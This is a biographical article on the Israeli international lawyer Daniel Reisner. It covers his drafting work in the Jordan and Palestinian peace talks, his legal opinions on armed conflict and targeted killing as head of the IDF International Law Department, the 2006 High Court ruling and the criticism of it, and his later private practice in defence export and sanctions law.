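# Daniel Reisner: career from Israeli military lawyer to private practice and writing on autonomous weapons

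## Legal training, early army service and the peace negotiations

Daniel Reisner (1963–2026) was an Israeli international lawyer. He headed the International Law Department of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) from 1995 to 2004, took part in Israel's peace negotiations with Jordan and the Palestinians, and later became a partner at the law firm Herzog Fox & Neeman. In 2014 he and two American law professors, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, published an article on autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. They argued that states should regulate such weapons under the existing law of war rather than ban them.

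Reisner took his law degree at Tel Aviv University in 1985 and joined the Israeli bar in 1987, according to his entry in a directory of lawyers, Martindale's *Daniel Reisner*. He entered the army's legal service before he had his licence. The Haaretz journalists Feldman and Blau (2009), in *Consent and advise*, date his arrival in the department to 1985, which fits the 19 years of government service listed in his law firm's profile, Herzog's *Daniel Reisner*. He retired as a colonel in 2004 but may have handed over the department earlier, because his successor's CV, IJL's *Pnina Sharvit Baruch*, has her in the post from 2003. He then opened his own practice, which merged into Herzog in 2008. On 15 July 2026, the American Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists published a notice of his death, AAJLJ's *In Memory of Adv. Daniel Reisner* (2026).

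### The International Law Department

The department belongs to the Military Advocate General's Corps, the legal branch of the IDF. In 2009 Feldman and Blau found about 20 officers with legal training working there, in a neglected building in the defence compound in Tel Aviv. It was called the International Law Branch until the start of the 1990s. The Hebrew acronym of that name spells a word for "imbecile", and the name was dropped after a senior officer complained. The department's head advised the General Staff and other senior officers, the Ministry of Defense and the Prime Minister's Office, according to *Colonel (Res.), Adv. Daniel Reisner*, a biography from ICT, an Israeli counter-terrorism institute where Reisner was a fellow.

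The unit is now a division. According to the IDF's *International Law Division* (2021), its officers train soldiers and advise on military operations, detention, the legality of weapons, agreements with the Palestinians and neighbouring states, and dealings with peacekeepers and foreign armies. The unit had different priorities when Reisner joined. The Israel Democracy Institute found in its report on the 2014 Gaza war that until the 1990s the lawyers dealt mainly with the law of occupation and with peace agreements. Commanders seldom asked them whether an operation was lawful, and their most direct role in combat was helping to draft rules of engagement.

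The department's work centres on the law of armed conflict, the international rules on how wars are fought, which many lawyers call international humanitarian law. Three of its rules matter most for Reisner's career. Distinction requires soldiers to aim attacks only at fighters and military objects, not at civilians. Proportionality prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule of precautions in attack requires planners and soldiers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as giving a warning.

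A state has to decide whether those rules apply. Under the law-enforcement model, it treats violence as crime and may use lethal force only as a last resort against an immediate threat. Under the armed-conflict model, it treats violence as war, and its forces may attack fighters because of what they are or do, even when they threaten nobody. The Jerusalem Post journalist Bob writes in *Meet the godfather of Israeli experts on international law and war crimes* that Reisner headed the department when it moved from law enforcement to armed conflict in its approach to Palestinian violence. That shift came with the Palestinian uprising of 2000.

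### The talks with Jordan, 1993 to 1994

Israel and Jordan began official talks after the Madrid peace conference of 1991, with the Jordanians and Palestinians in one delegation. The talks could not progress until Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) signed the first Oslo Accord on 13 September 1993. The accord freed Jordan to pursue its own interests, and Jordan signed an agenda with Israel the next day. But for months afterwards, according to Israel State Archives' *Negotiating peace between Israel and Jordan, September 1993-November 1994*, the teams made real progress only on the plague of flies that over-fertilised fields had brought to both sides of the valley.

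In May 1994 Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin and King Hussein met secretly in London and agreed to move the talks from Washington to the region. The teams first met there openly on 18 July, in a tent on the border, because the Jordanians insisted on this despite the heat. A week later the two leaders signed a declaration ending the state of war. The delegations then had to use the agreed principles to work out where the border would run and how much water each side would get.

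Reisner was then a major, aged about thirty. The main source on his role is Elyakim Rubinstein, who led the Israeli delegation and later became attorney general. In *On the Passing of a Star*, Rubinstein recalls that the army had assigned Reisner to help with military matters, but that he was soon working mainly on water, and also on the border. Noach Kinarti, the "experienced field man" who chaired the subcommittee on water, took him on as its legal adviser. Reisner handled the law and the drafting for Kinarti and others, who knew the water issues.

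Rubinstein, a friend who had been a guest at Reisner's wedding, wrote this tribute just after the funeral, so its praise needs discounting. The details about Kinarti and the subcommittee are harder to attribute to affection. Rubinstein also quotes praise from Jordanians who had no obvious reason to flatter an Israeli major. *Peacemaking: An Inside Story of the 1994 Jordanian-Israeli Treaty* (2006), by Majali, Anani and Haddadin, calls Reisner "a true gentleman and a knowledgeable lawyer". Abdul Salam Majali had led the Jordanian delegation before he became prime minister, and Munther Haddadin was Jordan's water expert, whom Rubinstein remembers as tough.

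Reisner's biographies describe his part in these and later talks as a "triple role" of negotiator, legal adviser and drafter. The phrase appears almost word for word in ICT's biography, in Herzog's and in *Col. Daniel Reisner* from JCFA, a Jerusalem policy institute, so it probably comes from a single CV and the three sources do not corroborate one another. It is still a fair description of the jobs he combined. A negotiator trades positions with the other side. A legal adviser tells his own side what a proposed term would commit it to, including in disputes that nobody has foreseen. A drafter must find wording that both governments can sign and then defend at home. These jobs were hard to separate in the water talks because much of the dispute was about wording.

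### "Rightful allocations"

Jordan wanted Israel to recognise its water rights, and the Palestinians were asking for recognition of theirs. Israel had long drawn heavily on the Jordan River, which left less for Jordan. Fischhendler, Wolf and Eckstein use interviews and documents to reconstruct Israel's objections to the term "water rights" in *Managing Water in the 21st Century*. A water right depends on hydrology, geography, past use and need, and no rule fixes how much each counts. An agreement based on rights would therefore have invited endless argument over the formula. Even an agreed formula could have produced new demands as Jordan's needs grew. Israel wanted the agreement to specify the amount, source, quality and price of the water instead.

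The 1993 agenda avoided the problem by referring to a "rightful water share" without defining it. Late in the talks, the negotiators settled on "rightful allocations". In Article 6 of the treaty, reprinted in the National Academy of Sciences' *Water for the Future* (1999), the parties recognise "the rightful allocations of both of them" in the waters of the Jordan and Yarmouk rivers and the groundwater of the Arava valley, in the quantities and quality set out in Annex II. "Rightful" gave Jordan an echo of "rights", while "allocations", tied to the annex, gave Israel its list of amounts, because the allocations were rightful only in the sense that the two governments had written them down. Haddadin and the Israeli water expert Uri Shamir later gave much the same explanation in a joint case study, the basis of WaterWiki's *Water Conflict and Cooperation/Jordan River Basin Part II*, calling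 the phrase a "psychological reference" to rights.

The annex uses similar drafting to avoid naming the Sea of Galilee. Jordan lacked reservoirs, so the two sides agreed to a swap in which Israel pumps extra water from the Yarmouk in winter and sends Jordan water from the lake in summer. Israel would not have the lake named because, in its view, Jordan had no shore on it and no claim to it. The treaty instead puts the source "directly upstream from the Deganya gates on the river", which is the lower end of the lake.

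Rubinstein does not credit Reisner with either phrase. Fischhendler, Wolf and Eckstein cite a "Rizner" (2005) for the reading of "rightful allocation" as whatever the two sides agreed on. This may well be Reisner, with his name transliterated from Hebrew, but that is a guess, and explaining the phrase eleven years later would not show that he wrote it. In any case, the final compromises on water and the border were political. Rabin and Hussein made them in Amman on the night of 16–17 October 1994, and the two countries signed the treaty on 26 October.

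Assessments of the drafting differ. Haddadin and Shamir judged that the agreement had worked well. But it gives Israel a fixed quantity of Yarmouk water and Jordan the rest, with no rule for sharing a shortage. In a later drought Israel's water commissioner announced that Jordan would get less than its allocation, then backed down when Jordan insisted on the agreed text. The annex also promised Jordan another 50 million cubic metres a year without settling where the water would come from or who would pay for it, and the two governments were still arguing about that in 1997. Zeitoun, Abdallah and colleagues (2019), in *The Yarmouk Tributary to the Jordan River I*, are much more critical. They find the annex too vague in some clauses and too rigid in others, and think it locked in an unfair division that reflected Israel's greater power.

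These judgements can be reconciled. The wording allowed both governments to sign in October 1994, when neither could sign the other's version, and the annex's figures held up when Jordan needed to rely on them. But where the annex gave no figure, the vagueness that had helped the negotiators left later officials with the dispute. *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive* (Fischhendler, 2008) uses the same agreement as a test case for this danger.

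Reisner also became involved in the border negotiations, where the negotiators used a time-limited arrangement instead of vague wording. Apart from a short stretch near Eilat, the border had never been marked on the ground, and Israeli fields and wells in the Arava had spread into Jordanian territory. A land exchange resolved most of this, except for farmland at Naharayim and Zofar. Israel accepted Jordanian sovereignty there, and Jordan let Israeli farmers keep working the land under a special 25-year regime that the parties could extend. King Abdullah later decided to end the arrangement. A Jordanian official told The Jordan Times, in *Water deals with Israel not affected by Baqoura and Ghumar annexes*, that the water agreements remained intact.

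### The talks with the Palestinians

The Interim Agreement of September 1995, often called Oslo II, extended Palestinian self-rule to parts of the West Bank. Reisner "negotiated and drafted" both this agreement and the Jordan treaty, according to *Adv. Daniel Reisner*, a biography from the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists (IJL), where he was deputy president. Another lawyer on it was Sharvit Baruch, his colleague in the department, who had been a legal adviser and senior member of the delegations to the Palestinian talks since 1993. Credit for particular clauses is even harder to assign here than for the Jordan treaty.

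The 1995 water article differed from the treaty of the year before. The Palestinians insisted on water "rights" rather than "allocations", partly because rights would strengthen their claim to land, and Israel had already conceded the word in the 1993 Oslo Accord. The negotiators therefore first worked out amounts from population and irrigation needs, then presented these as water rights and left the definition of those rights to talks on a permanent settlement. Israel also preferred "coordinated" to "joint" management, because "joint" would have suggested shared ownership. Under coordination, each side remained in charge of its own domain and had a veto in the committee that ran the arrangement.

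Israel and the Palestinians never reached a permanent settlement. According to his biographies, Reisner attended the main talks meant to continue or complete the process: Wye River in 1998, where Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat agreed on further Israeli withdrawals; Camp David in July 2000, where President Bill Clinton failed to bring Arafat and Prime Minister Ehud Barak to a final agreement; and Taba, Egypt, where negotiators tried again in January 2001. Rubinstein, who was at Camp David, confirms that Reisner was there. Rubinstein was not at Taba, and the evidence that Reisner was at Taba and Wye River comes from the biographies.

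In Rubinstein's account, Barak telephoned him on a Thursday evening in January 2001, shortly before George W. Bush succeeded Clinton, while Rubinstein was driving to Tel Aviv. Barak wanted to write to Clinton, Bush, Arafat, the UN secretary-general, the president of Egypt, the king of Jordan and the prime minister of Sweden, which then held the presidency of the European Union. He wanted to tell them that everything Israel had offered at Camp David and Taba was null and void because the Palestinians had rejected it. Rubinstein composed a text on the road, called Reisner and went to his office, where they finished it together. Barak approved of Reisner's involvement and reported the next day that the letters had gone out.

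In diplomacy, a rejected offer tends to become the starting point of the next round, even though it does not normally bind anyone. The letters put on record that Israel would not accept the offer as a starting point. Reisner's work had by then moved far from water quantities, as the attorney general wanted his help with a message from the prime minister to heads of state.

Letters sent before Bush took office on 20 January could not have withdrawn what Israel offered at Taba, because those talks opened the next day. Rubinstein was writing 25 years later and may have conflated two events. The discrepancy casts doubt on the timing, or on the mention of Taba, more than on the evening's work with Reisner.

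It is also unclear how long Reisner went on negotiating. The ICT and JCFA biographies date his service on the peace delegations from 1994 to 2000, and ICT names Rabin, Shimon Peres, Netanyahu and Barak as the prime ministers he advised. Herzog gives "from 1994 onwards" and adds Ariel Sharon. IJL extends the period to 2014 and lists every prime minister of those years, including Ehud Olmert. Part of the difference is due to the age of the ICT text, which describes Reisner's own law firm and does not mention Herzog, so it probably dates from between 2005 and 2008. Its age cannot explain why it omits Sharon, who took office in 2001. Perhaps ICT counted only formal delegations and IJL counted advice of any kind.

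The last negotiation on IJL's list is the round sponsored by US Secretary of State John Kerry, which collapsed in 2014. Neither the other three biographies nor Rubinstein's tribute mentions it. Poplin (2015), introducing Reisner to an American audience in January 2015 on *The Lawfare Podcast, Episode #106*, singled out the Camp David summit, but added that Reisner still advised senior members of the government on international law and operational security. That advisory work makes IJL's claim plausible, but the claim needs confirmation from a second source, ideally someone who took part in the Kerry talks. By the time of those talks, Reisner had been out of the army for about ten years, so if he took part, he did so as a private lawyer whom the government had called back.

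## Legal advice on armed force as head of the International Law Department, 1995 to 2004

In the summer of 2000 Reisner was Barak's lawyer for the peace talks while also preparing the army for their collapse. He later told Bob he had thought Israel was "probably going to war" if the Camp David summit failed. His department had to work out which rules soldiers would follow in that event.

### From policing to armed conflict

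Until the autumn of 2000, Israeli soldiers in the West Bank and Gaza followed police rules of engagement, which belong to the law-enforcement model. Reisner described these rules at a press briefing on 15 November 2000, and the ultra-Orthodox weekly Dei'ah veDibur printed excerpts as *The IDF's View of the Non-Peace* (2000). Soldiers could use live fire only in self-defence, and they had orders to wait until someone shot at them. In war, by contrast, soldiers may fire at a military target without firing a warning shot or aiming at the feet.

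Reisner told Bob that an incident at Joseph's Tomb, a shrine in Nablus, had exposed the weakness of the police rules. Policemen of the Palestinian Authority, the self-rule government created by the Oslo agreements, fired on Israeli soldiers there, and the soldiers did not know whether they could shoot back. Reisner raised this with the head of operations, and the deputy chief of staff, Uzi Dayan, became convinced that there was a problem. New rules were then written on the armed-conflict model, with a note that they would apply only once the chief of staff decided that an armed conflict had erupted. Rubinstein, by then attorney general, approved them. When the second intifada, or Palestinian uprising, broke out in full force, the chief of staff, Shaul Mofaz, signed an order declaring an armed conflict, which brought the rules into effect. Reisner said, "On that day we went to war with the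 Palestinians."

Reisner placed his conversation with the head of operations in July 2000, "four months" before the uprising. The uprising actually began about two months later, at the end of September, after the opposition leader Ariel Sharon visited the Temple Mount in Jerusalem. July is probably right, because the Camp David summit took place that month and Reisner was worried about its failure. He may have been counting to November, when he explained the new position to the press. He gave no date for the shooting at the tomb. If it prompted rules written before the uprising, it cannot have been the battle there in October 2000 and was more likely the fighting of September 1996.

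The Israeli army used the language of armed conflict in 1996, before applying the idea to an entire uprising in 2000. According to Human Rights Watch's *The Obligations of Israel and the Palestinian Authority Under International Law*, the army classed the 1996 clashes as "combat incidents" and declined to have the military police investigate them.

At first, soldiers' orders changed less than Reisner's talk of going to war suggests. On 8 November 2000 his deputy, Sharvit Baruch, told Human Rights Watch that the army was still deciding how to classify the conflict, which it considered "somewhere in the middle". A week later Reisner said that he had offered to revisit the rules of engagement and that the army had replied "we'd rather not". He listed two changes: helicopters had attacked specific sites, after several hours' notice and some warning shots, and soldiers no longer had to wait for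 the first bullet. Reisner was answering accusations of excessive force that day, so he had reason to stress restraint. His emphasis was different when he spoke to Craig Jones, a geographer who studies military lawyers. Jones recalls in the magazine Cabinet that Reisner said he came to see the relationship as one of war because this would allow the army to do things it otherwise could not.

Reisner's factual case rested on weapons and territory. During the first intifada, Israel had controlled all of the West Bank and Gaza. By 2000, he said, 97% of Palestinians lived under Palestinian control, and some of their security forces were joining the fighting. The Israeli human rights group B'Tselem also reported in *Illusions of Restraint* (2000) that Palestinians now had many weapons, though it cited Reisner's briefing. But by his own count, there were 1,351 armed attacks and 3,734 attacks without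 live weapons in about six weeks, so nearly three quarters of the incidents involved no live fire. Human Rights Watch argued that policing standards still applied to protests, even violent ones. It also denied that any "somewhere in the middle" regime existed, and accused Israel of choosing provisions from both sets of rules without accepting the full duties of either.

The new model also changed what the army did after a death. In January 2001 Reisner told Amnesty International that "no army carries out investigations in warfare". Amnesty International (2001) objected that this let the army kill people it accused of attacks without investigating each death. Human Rights Watch noted that the army did open some inquiries, apparently in part because of press attention. In other cases the army relied on a review by the soldiers' own commander, whose career might suffer if he found fault.

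### The targeted-killing opinion

The armed-conflict model gave Israel a legal basis for targeted killing, the planned and openly acknowledged killing of a chosen person who is not in custody. On 9 November 2000 Israeli forces killed Hussein Abayat, a Fatah activist whom Israel accused of attacks around Bethlehem. At the briefing six days later, Reisner said that the army considered people who attacked Israelis to be combatants and therefore "legitimate targets".

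He later traced the department's formal opinion to a different death, that of Thabet Thabet, a dentist and local Fatah leader. Army snipers shot him in daylight in his home town of Tulkarm on 31 December 2000. He had a reputation as a supporter of peace, but Israel later said that he led a Fatah militia. Until then, Reisner told Feldman and Blau, Israel could deny such killings or ask whose helicopter had fired the missile. Now people were accusing the army of shooting a civilian in cold blood. *Extraordinary Measures*, a 2018 Intercept article based on interviews with several of the department's former lawyers, reports that the chief of staff called the department. Its lawyers had to say whether the state could treat suspected terrorists like an army and kill them openly.

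Reisner worked on the answer with Sharvit Baruch, Gabriella Blum and a few others. Blum had joined the department in 1995 and later became a Harvard law professor. She explained that in an ordinary war, a soldier may shoot any member of the enemy's forces, even one who is asleep. The lawyers did not want to give the army that much freedom, but they thought the violence was more than policing could handle. They argued over how good the intelligence had to be, who should authorise an attack, and whether a 15-year-old in a Hamas uniform became a target by throwing a petrol bomb.

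They settled on three conditions. The target had to have a direct and active role in hostilities, which in practice covered the commander who ordered a suicide bombing but not the technician who built the bomb. The army was not allowed to kill anyone it could feasibly arrest. And it had to make every effort to avoid harming civilians. The attorney general approved the principles, and the army received them as legal guidelines.

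The first condition comes from the armed-conflict model and the second from law enforcement. Reisner said that the arrest condition had "zero precedent" and called it "a total invention". He named the mixture "armed conflict, short of war", though Sharvit Baruch conceded that the phrase "legally, has no meaning". He also credited the department with the idea that a state can be in armed conflict with a non-state group. This overstates its role, because the law of armed conflict already covered civil wars between governments and armed groups. The department's narrower innovation was to apply rules of war to attackers from a territory that Israel occupied, and then limit those rules with a duty taken from law enforcement.

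### Washington changes its position

The United States at first rejected the argument. In April 2001 Reisner met George Mitchell, a former US senator who was leading an international inquiry into the violence, and told him that fighting terrorism above a certain level is combat, not law enforcement. Sharvit Baruch remembered Mitchell replying that terrorists are criminals and that Israel could only arrest them. According to Reisner, the inquiry's report called on Israel to stop defining the violence as armed conflict and return to law enforcement. In July the US ambassador, Martin Indyk, described Israel's attacks as "extrajudicial killings".

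After the attacks of September 11, the US government adopted a war model of its own. Reisner told Feldman and Blau that "four months and four planes" had changed the American position, and that without the planes the thesis might never have developed on such a scale. American lawyers later used the Israeli material. In 2010 the Justice Department quoted from the Israeli court case in a memo justifying an attack on Anwar al-Awlaki, an American jihadist propagandist in Yemen. Reisner said "I could sue him for plagiarism!" about a 2012 speech in which Attorney General Eric Holder defended killing people who posed an imminent threat, where capture was not feasible and the attack complied with the law of war.

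### The High Court judgment of December 2006

Two human rights organisations, one Israeli and one Palestinian, petitioned Israel's High Court against the policy on 24 January 2002. The court froze the case in 2005, after Israel suspended the killings under a ceasefire, and reopened it when they resumed. Its ruling, *Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel* (2006), came on 13 December 2006, about two years after Reisner left the army.

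The court rejected an important part of the government's case, the argument that its targets were combatants, which Mariner (2006) reported at the time in *The Israeli Supreme Court Rules on "Targeted Killings"*. Reisner had also called them combatants in November 2000. The court held that they were civilians, who lose their protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". This wording comes from Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that Israel has not joined, but the judges held that the rule binds Israel as customary law. Reisner said that the court had endorsed the opinion, and The Intercept wrote that it "embraced" the department's arguments and added one condition, but both accounts leave out the court's rejection of the combatant argument.

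The state won on the larger question. The court agreed that an armed conflict existed, classed it as international, and declined to rule in advance that targeted killings are always lawful or always unlawful. It preferred arrest, but accepted that arrest may be impossible or put soldiers at great risk.

The judges then read "direct part" and "for such time" so broadly that the state recovered much of what it had lost. Eichensehr (2007) explains in *On Target?* that direct participation covers anyone who performs a combatant's functions, including those who plan an attack, decide on it or send the attacker. It also covers people who provide services to fighters, arguably including the bomb technician whom the department's own condition had protected. A person who has made a terrorist organisation his "home" and commits a chain of attacks remains a target while he rests between them. The court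 did not limit how long a rest could last, so the army could attack him for weeks, whereas the traditional reading allowed this only in the hours around an attack.

Eichensehr objects that if membership is enough, the army no longer has to prove an immediate threat, and mistakes become more likely. When a person is on the way to an attack, the timing itself is evidence that the threat is real and that force may be necessary. Membership is also hard to establish because, as Blum and Philip Heymann observed in *Law and Policy of Targeted Killing* (2010), people drift in and out of such groups without any ritual to mark it. In *A Tightrope Walk between Legality and Legitimacy* (2008), Keller and Forowicz approve of the court's decision to treat the targets as civilians but find its idea of direct participation too broad.

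The court also required the army to respect proportionality and an independent committee to examine attacks that harm civilians, and it allowed for judicial review. Plaw (2020), in *Israeli Compliance with Legal Guidelines for Targeted Killing*, found strong evidence that Israel had since followed the court's criteria for choosing and carrying out attacks, but too little information to judge proportionality. He doubted the committee's independence and found no evidence of any judicial review.

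Casualty counts differ. The Public Committee Against Torture in Israel, one of the two petitioners, reported roughly 300 targets and 150 civilians killed in the first five years, with hundreds more injured. B'Tselem's lower count, cited by Keller and Forowicz, was 338 Palestinians killed between 29 September 2000 and 28 February 2007, of whom 210 were targets and 128 were bystanders. The two groups evidently classified cases differently, but bystanders made up at least a third of the dead in both counts.

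### Lawyers at the targeting meetings

Lawyers from the department began attending meetings on targets and operational plans at the end of the 1990s, and did so regularly once the uprising started. Reisner said this was because the army had reclassified its work from policing to military action and because commanders had heard about plans for an International Criminal Court. He imagined their reaction as "I might find myself in that court; where is my lawyer?"

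Reisner went to the first discussions of targeted killings alone, because he was senior enough that nobody would tell him to leave. The officers did not understand why he was there, and he had to persuade them that he had not come to replace them. Over time they learned the legal tests and recited them so readily that the lawyers felt unnecessary.

Reisner classed proposals as white, gray or black. He would allow a white case and prohibit a black one, but "I do not stop at gray". In a gray case he told the army that he would try to defend the action and might fail. He said this explained the department's permissive reputation, since it had defended policies at the edge of the law, such as house demolitions, deportations and sending a neighbour to knock on a dangerous door. Asked how often he had opposed a proposal outright, he described one occasion, when a senior officer gave up a plan after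 Reisner warned that he would probably have to start legal proceedings against him.

Reisner insisted that the decision was the commander's. Once, when there were 15 minutes to approve an operation that might harm civilians, a senior officer walked in, pointed at Reisner and asked, "Has he authorized it already?" Reisner gave a speech to the room explaining that the decision and the responsibility were the commander's, and then gave his tentative opinion.

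A commander who hears his lawyer's view, and knows that the lawyer will defend him afterwards, is not deciding alone. Reisner acknowledged this when he told Feldman and Blau that everyone who takes part in a decision, "the lawyer included, is a partner to the decision". The official inquiry into Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon raised the related concern that reliance on legal advice could shift responsibility from commanders and politicians to their advisers. According to the summary in the University of Oxford's *War Lawyers*, Jones argues that lawyers in targeting operations restrain violence but also enable it, legitimise it and sometimes extend it. Reisner's method fits that description, because it prohibited only black cases and left all the gray ones to the army.

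### An exercise in proportionality

In July 2002 the air force dropped a one-ton bomb on the Gaza City home of Salah Shehade, Hamas's military leader. It killed him and 13 civilians, eight of them children, according to The Intercept. Major General Amos Yadlin recalled in The New York Sun's *Israel Faces 'Tragic Dilemma' Over Targeted Killing* that he "woke up horrified" one morning in 2002 to learn how many civilians had died, probably in this strike. That afternoon he called the philosopher Asa Kasher, and the two began to write ethical guidelines. They asked a mathematician for a formula for acceptable civilian deaths.

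Reisner belonged to a team under Yadlin that tried to answer the question directly. Feldman and Blau describe the puzzle its members received. A Palestinian bachelor in Gaza, aged 18 to 45, will certainly kill an Israeli man in the same age range tomorrow. The army has one chance to stop him, with a missile that is certain to work. How many other Palestinian bachelors of that age may the missile kill? The members wrote their answers on slips of paper, and these ranged from zero to "as many as needed". Reisner's answer was two, and the average was 3.14.

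The puzzle reduces the proportionality rule to the question of how many lives may be lost to save another. It fixes the military advantage at one life saved, removes all doubt about the intelligence and the weapon, and leaves out children.

Real cases are uncertain. Suppose there is only an even chance that the man would have attacked, and an even chance that the missile will kill him. The strike then saves a quarter of a life on average. Someone who accepts two bystander deaths for each life saved could accept, on average, at most one death in every two such strikes. At the same ratio, that person could accept the 13 civilian deaths in the Shehade strike only if it were certain to save at least seven lives.

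But the rate cannot serve as a general formula. Yadlin gave the example of a bomber who is about to kill 20 people in a restaurant and is in a car with three innocent passengers. At 3.14 deaths per life saved, the army could kill 62 bystanders to stop him, which few people would defend. The law also does not measure military advantage only in lives. The average is unreliable as well, because "as many as needed" is not a number and someone must have left it out or replaced it.

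Reisner did not treat 3.14 as a rule. He noticed that younger people gave higher numbers than older ones, that people with families gave higher numbers than bachelors, and that answers varied with political outlook. He said he did not know the right answer, only that someone must ask the question before an attack. If the commander had asked it and answered reasonably, the lawyer's task was done. That is a modest standard, because two reasonable commanders could reach very different numbers. Reisner later complained to Bob that the law of proportionality was far too vague to be useful. A study described by the Israel Democracy Institute supports this complaint. It gave two wartime scenarios to experts, including 234 American and Israeli officers, who disagreed about how much civilian harm was legitimate. The Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than the American officers did.

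### "International law progresses through violations"

Reisner made his best-known statement to Feldman and Blau in early 2009, just after an Israeli offensive in Gaza. "If you do something for long enough, the world will accept it," he said, adding, "International law progresses through violations." He said that if private law worked this way, drivers would raise the speed limit by speeding and taxpayers would cut income tax to 4%. His examples were Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which the UN Security Council condemned, and targeted killing. "We invented the targeted assassination thesis and we had to push it," he said. He thought that eight years later, targeted killing was at the centre of what the world considered legitimate.

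Reisner's description of customary law is partly right. Custom forms from what states do and what they believe to be lawful, so a breach can begin a new rule if other states come to accept it. Repetition alone is not enough, because other states' protests can prevent the rule from forming. Reisner's examples are also weaker than he suggested. He said that everyone now regarded the reactor strike as preventive self-defence, yet Eichensehr had found two years earlier that international lawyers still resisted preventive force. The UN General Assembly and the European Union had both condemned Israel's targeted killings. The main state to change its position was the United States, and Reisner himself attributed that change to September 11. When he said "we had to push it", he went beyond describing how custom forms and presented the change as something that Israel's lawyers set out to achieve.

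Orna Ben-Naftali, then dean of a law faculty in Israel, told Feldman and Blau that international law had become bankrupt because governments used it only to justify force. She said legal advice had made it possible to treat most adult men and most buildings in Gaza as targets, and she held the advisers culpable. She was speaking about the offensive of 2008 to 2009, when Reisner no longer headed the department, but his advice in gray cases is the kind she had in mind. Blum answered in the same article that a legal distinction should be adapted rather than scrapped when it is used cynically.

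Noura Erakat, a Palestinian-American human rights lawyer, criticized Reisner's phrase "armed conflict, short of war" in The Intercept's *Why Israel's — and America's — Legal Justifications for Assassinations Don't Add Up*. She argues that it let Israel escape the burdens of every existing legal category. Under the law of occupation, Israeli forces would have had to act as police. Under Protocol I, Palestinian fighters would have gained the right to fight and the protections of prisoners of war. Under Protocol II, which governs civil wars, Israel would have had to treat the Palestinians as part of its own society. Erakat is right that the department's approach exposed Palestinian fighters to attack without giving them a soldier's rights. Her charge that Israel created new law fits the 2000 opinion better than the 2006 judgment, which rests on a stretched reading of an article of Protocol I.

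Blum, who helped write the rules, told The Intercept in 2018 that the lawyers had meant targeted killing to be used rarely, against senior figures, when no alternative remained. "The exception ends up swallowing the rule," she said. She thought that Israel had come to use it partly to show that it was doing something, and that the scale of American drone strikes could not be right. She said that once a lawyer produces a legal theory, it "is no longer yours", but she did not regret the original advice and still considered it correct.

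Reisner expressed no such doubts. He told The Intercept that the lawyers had treated the question of when the army may kill with "almost religious reverence". He also said Israel had less use for targeted killing by then, because regular combat in Gaza gave both sides "ample opportunities to shoot at one another directly". That remark is now out of date, because Israel has since hunted individual participants in the Hamas massacre of 7 October 2023. According to a legal analysis in Just Security, many of those attacks were almost certainly lawful and some were possibly unlawful.

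In the interview with Bob, Reisner gave a fuller defence, saying that Israel kept to the rules even against enemies who ignored them. "We need to be who we are, not who they are," he said. He added that compliance let Israel ask its critics what they would have done differently. In 2009, he publicly disagreed with senior officers in his old department who argued that civilians who stayed on a roof to protect a house after a warning could count as fighters. He said such people remained civilians and the army could not target them, though an attack on the house might lawfully kill them as collateral damage.

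## Private practice and public advocacy after 2004

When Reisner publicly disagreed with his old department in 2009, he was a partner at the commercial law firm Herzog Fox & Neeman. His own practice had merged into the firm the year before, and he ran its work in public international law, defence and homeland security. By 2016, according to Bob, private clients took up at least 80 percent of his time.

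### Defence companies and their regulator

According to Herzog, Reisner developed two specialities in his own firm, mainly for foreign clients. These were the commercial and regulatory side of large defence and homeland-security projects, and public international law, which governs relations between states. Few lawyers outside government or universities make a living from public international law.

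The regulatory work might involve an Israeli company that wants to sell a radar to a foreign army. The company's lawyer first works out whether the radar, its software and its technical data count as military equipment or as dual-use goods, meaning civilian products with military uses, because different rules apply to each. Under Israel's Defense Export Control Law of 2007, the company generally needs one licence from the Ministry of Defense to market a military product abroad and a second to export it, so it can break the law by giving a sales presentation before it has the first licence. The ministry will ask who the buyer is and who will finally use the radar, and a careful lawyer writes the contract so that the company can withdraw if the ministry refuses. If the radar contains American parts, the company may also need permission from the US government. The lawyer also checks the buyer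 and its banks against sanctions lists, and may have to repeat much of this work if the buyer later wants to resell the radar.

In private practice, Reisner represented companies in their dealings with the Ministry of Defense, which he had advised while in uniform. They were presumably paying in part for his knowledge of how its officials thought. Herzog's biography of him for WorldECR, a trade journal on export controls, lists Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Pratt & Whitney and Palantir among his clients, along with Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Philips. It does not describe his work for any of them. Controls on dual-use goods can cover encryption and advanced electronics, which may explain why the list includes companies that sell no weapons.

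Reisner's profile at the firm lists two deals, again without describing his role. In one, the British arms company BAE Systems sold its Israeli subsidiary Rokar to Elbit Systems, an Israeli defence company. In the other, Leonardo DRS, a subsidiary of the Italian defence group Leonardo, agreed to acquire the Israeli radar maker RADA Electronic Industries. Herzog represented the foreign company in both deals. A sale like RADA's needs more than a corporate lawyer because it gives a foreign group control of Israeli military technology, and a government may want a say in who owns such a company as well as in what it exports.

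Sanctions became another large part of the practice. The directory Who's Who Legal ranked Reisner among its "global elite" in that field in 2019. The firm's later talks and client notes covered banking with the United Arab Emirates after the Abraham Accords and how the sanctions over Ukraine affected Israeli companies.

Less is public about the work in international law, most of which was confidential. Herzog Fox & Neeman's *Public International Law* gives examples without naming clients. The department advised companies on disputes over newly discovered natural resources, and governments and private bodies on border disputes. It also represented a group of European companies in a criminal investigation into their alleged involvement in war crimes. Reisner, who led the department, had earlier advised officers who worried about being investigated for war crimes themselves.

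### Government advice and teaching

Reisner continued to advise the government alongside his private work, and Bob wrote in 2016 that he was still involved in its initiatives "behind the scenes". None of his profiles explains how he separated this advice from his work for companies that needed the same government's approval, though none suggests that he handled it badly.

He also taught at Israeli academic institutions. Herzog's profile lists three and IJL's lists two, probably because the profiles date from different years. For at least two years he coached start-ups for Microsoft's Global Accelerator programme in negotiation, a skill he had learned in the talks with Jordan.

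### Why Israel should follow the rules

In the 2016 interview with Bob, Reisner defended Israel's decision to comply with treaties it had not signed, even against Hamas and Hezbollah, which "don't play by these rules, because they don't care". He said Israel had "every excuse in the world" not to comply, but he thought compliance was right in itself and made the country easier to defend against its critics.

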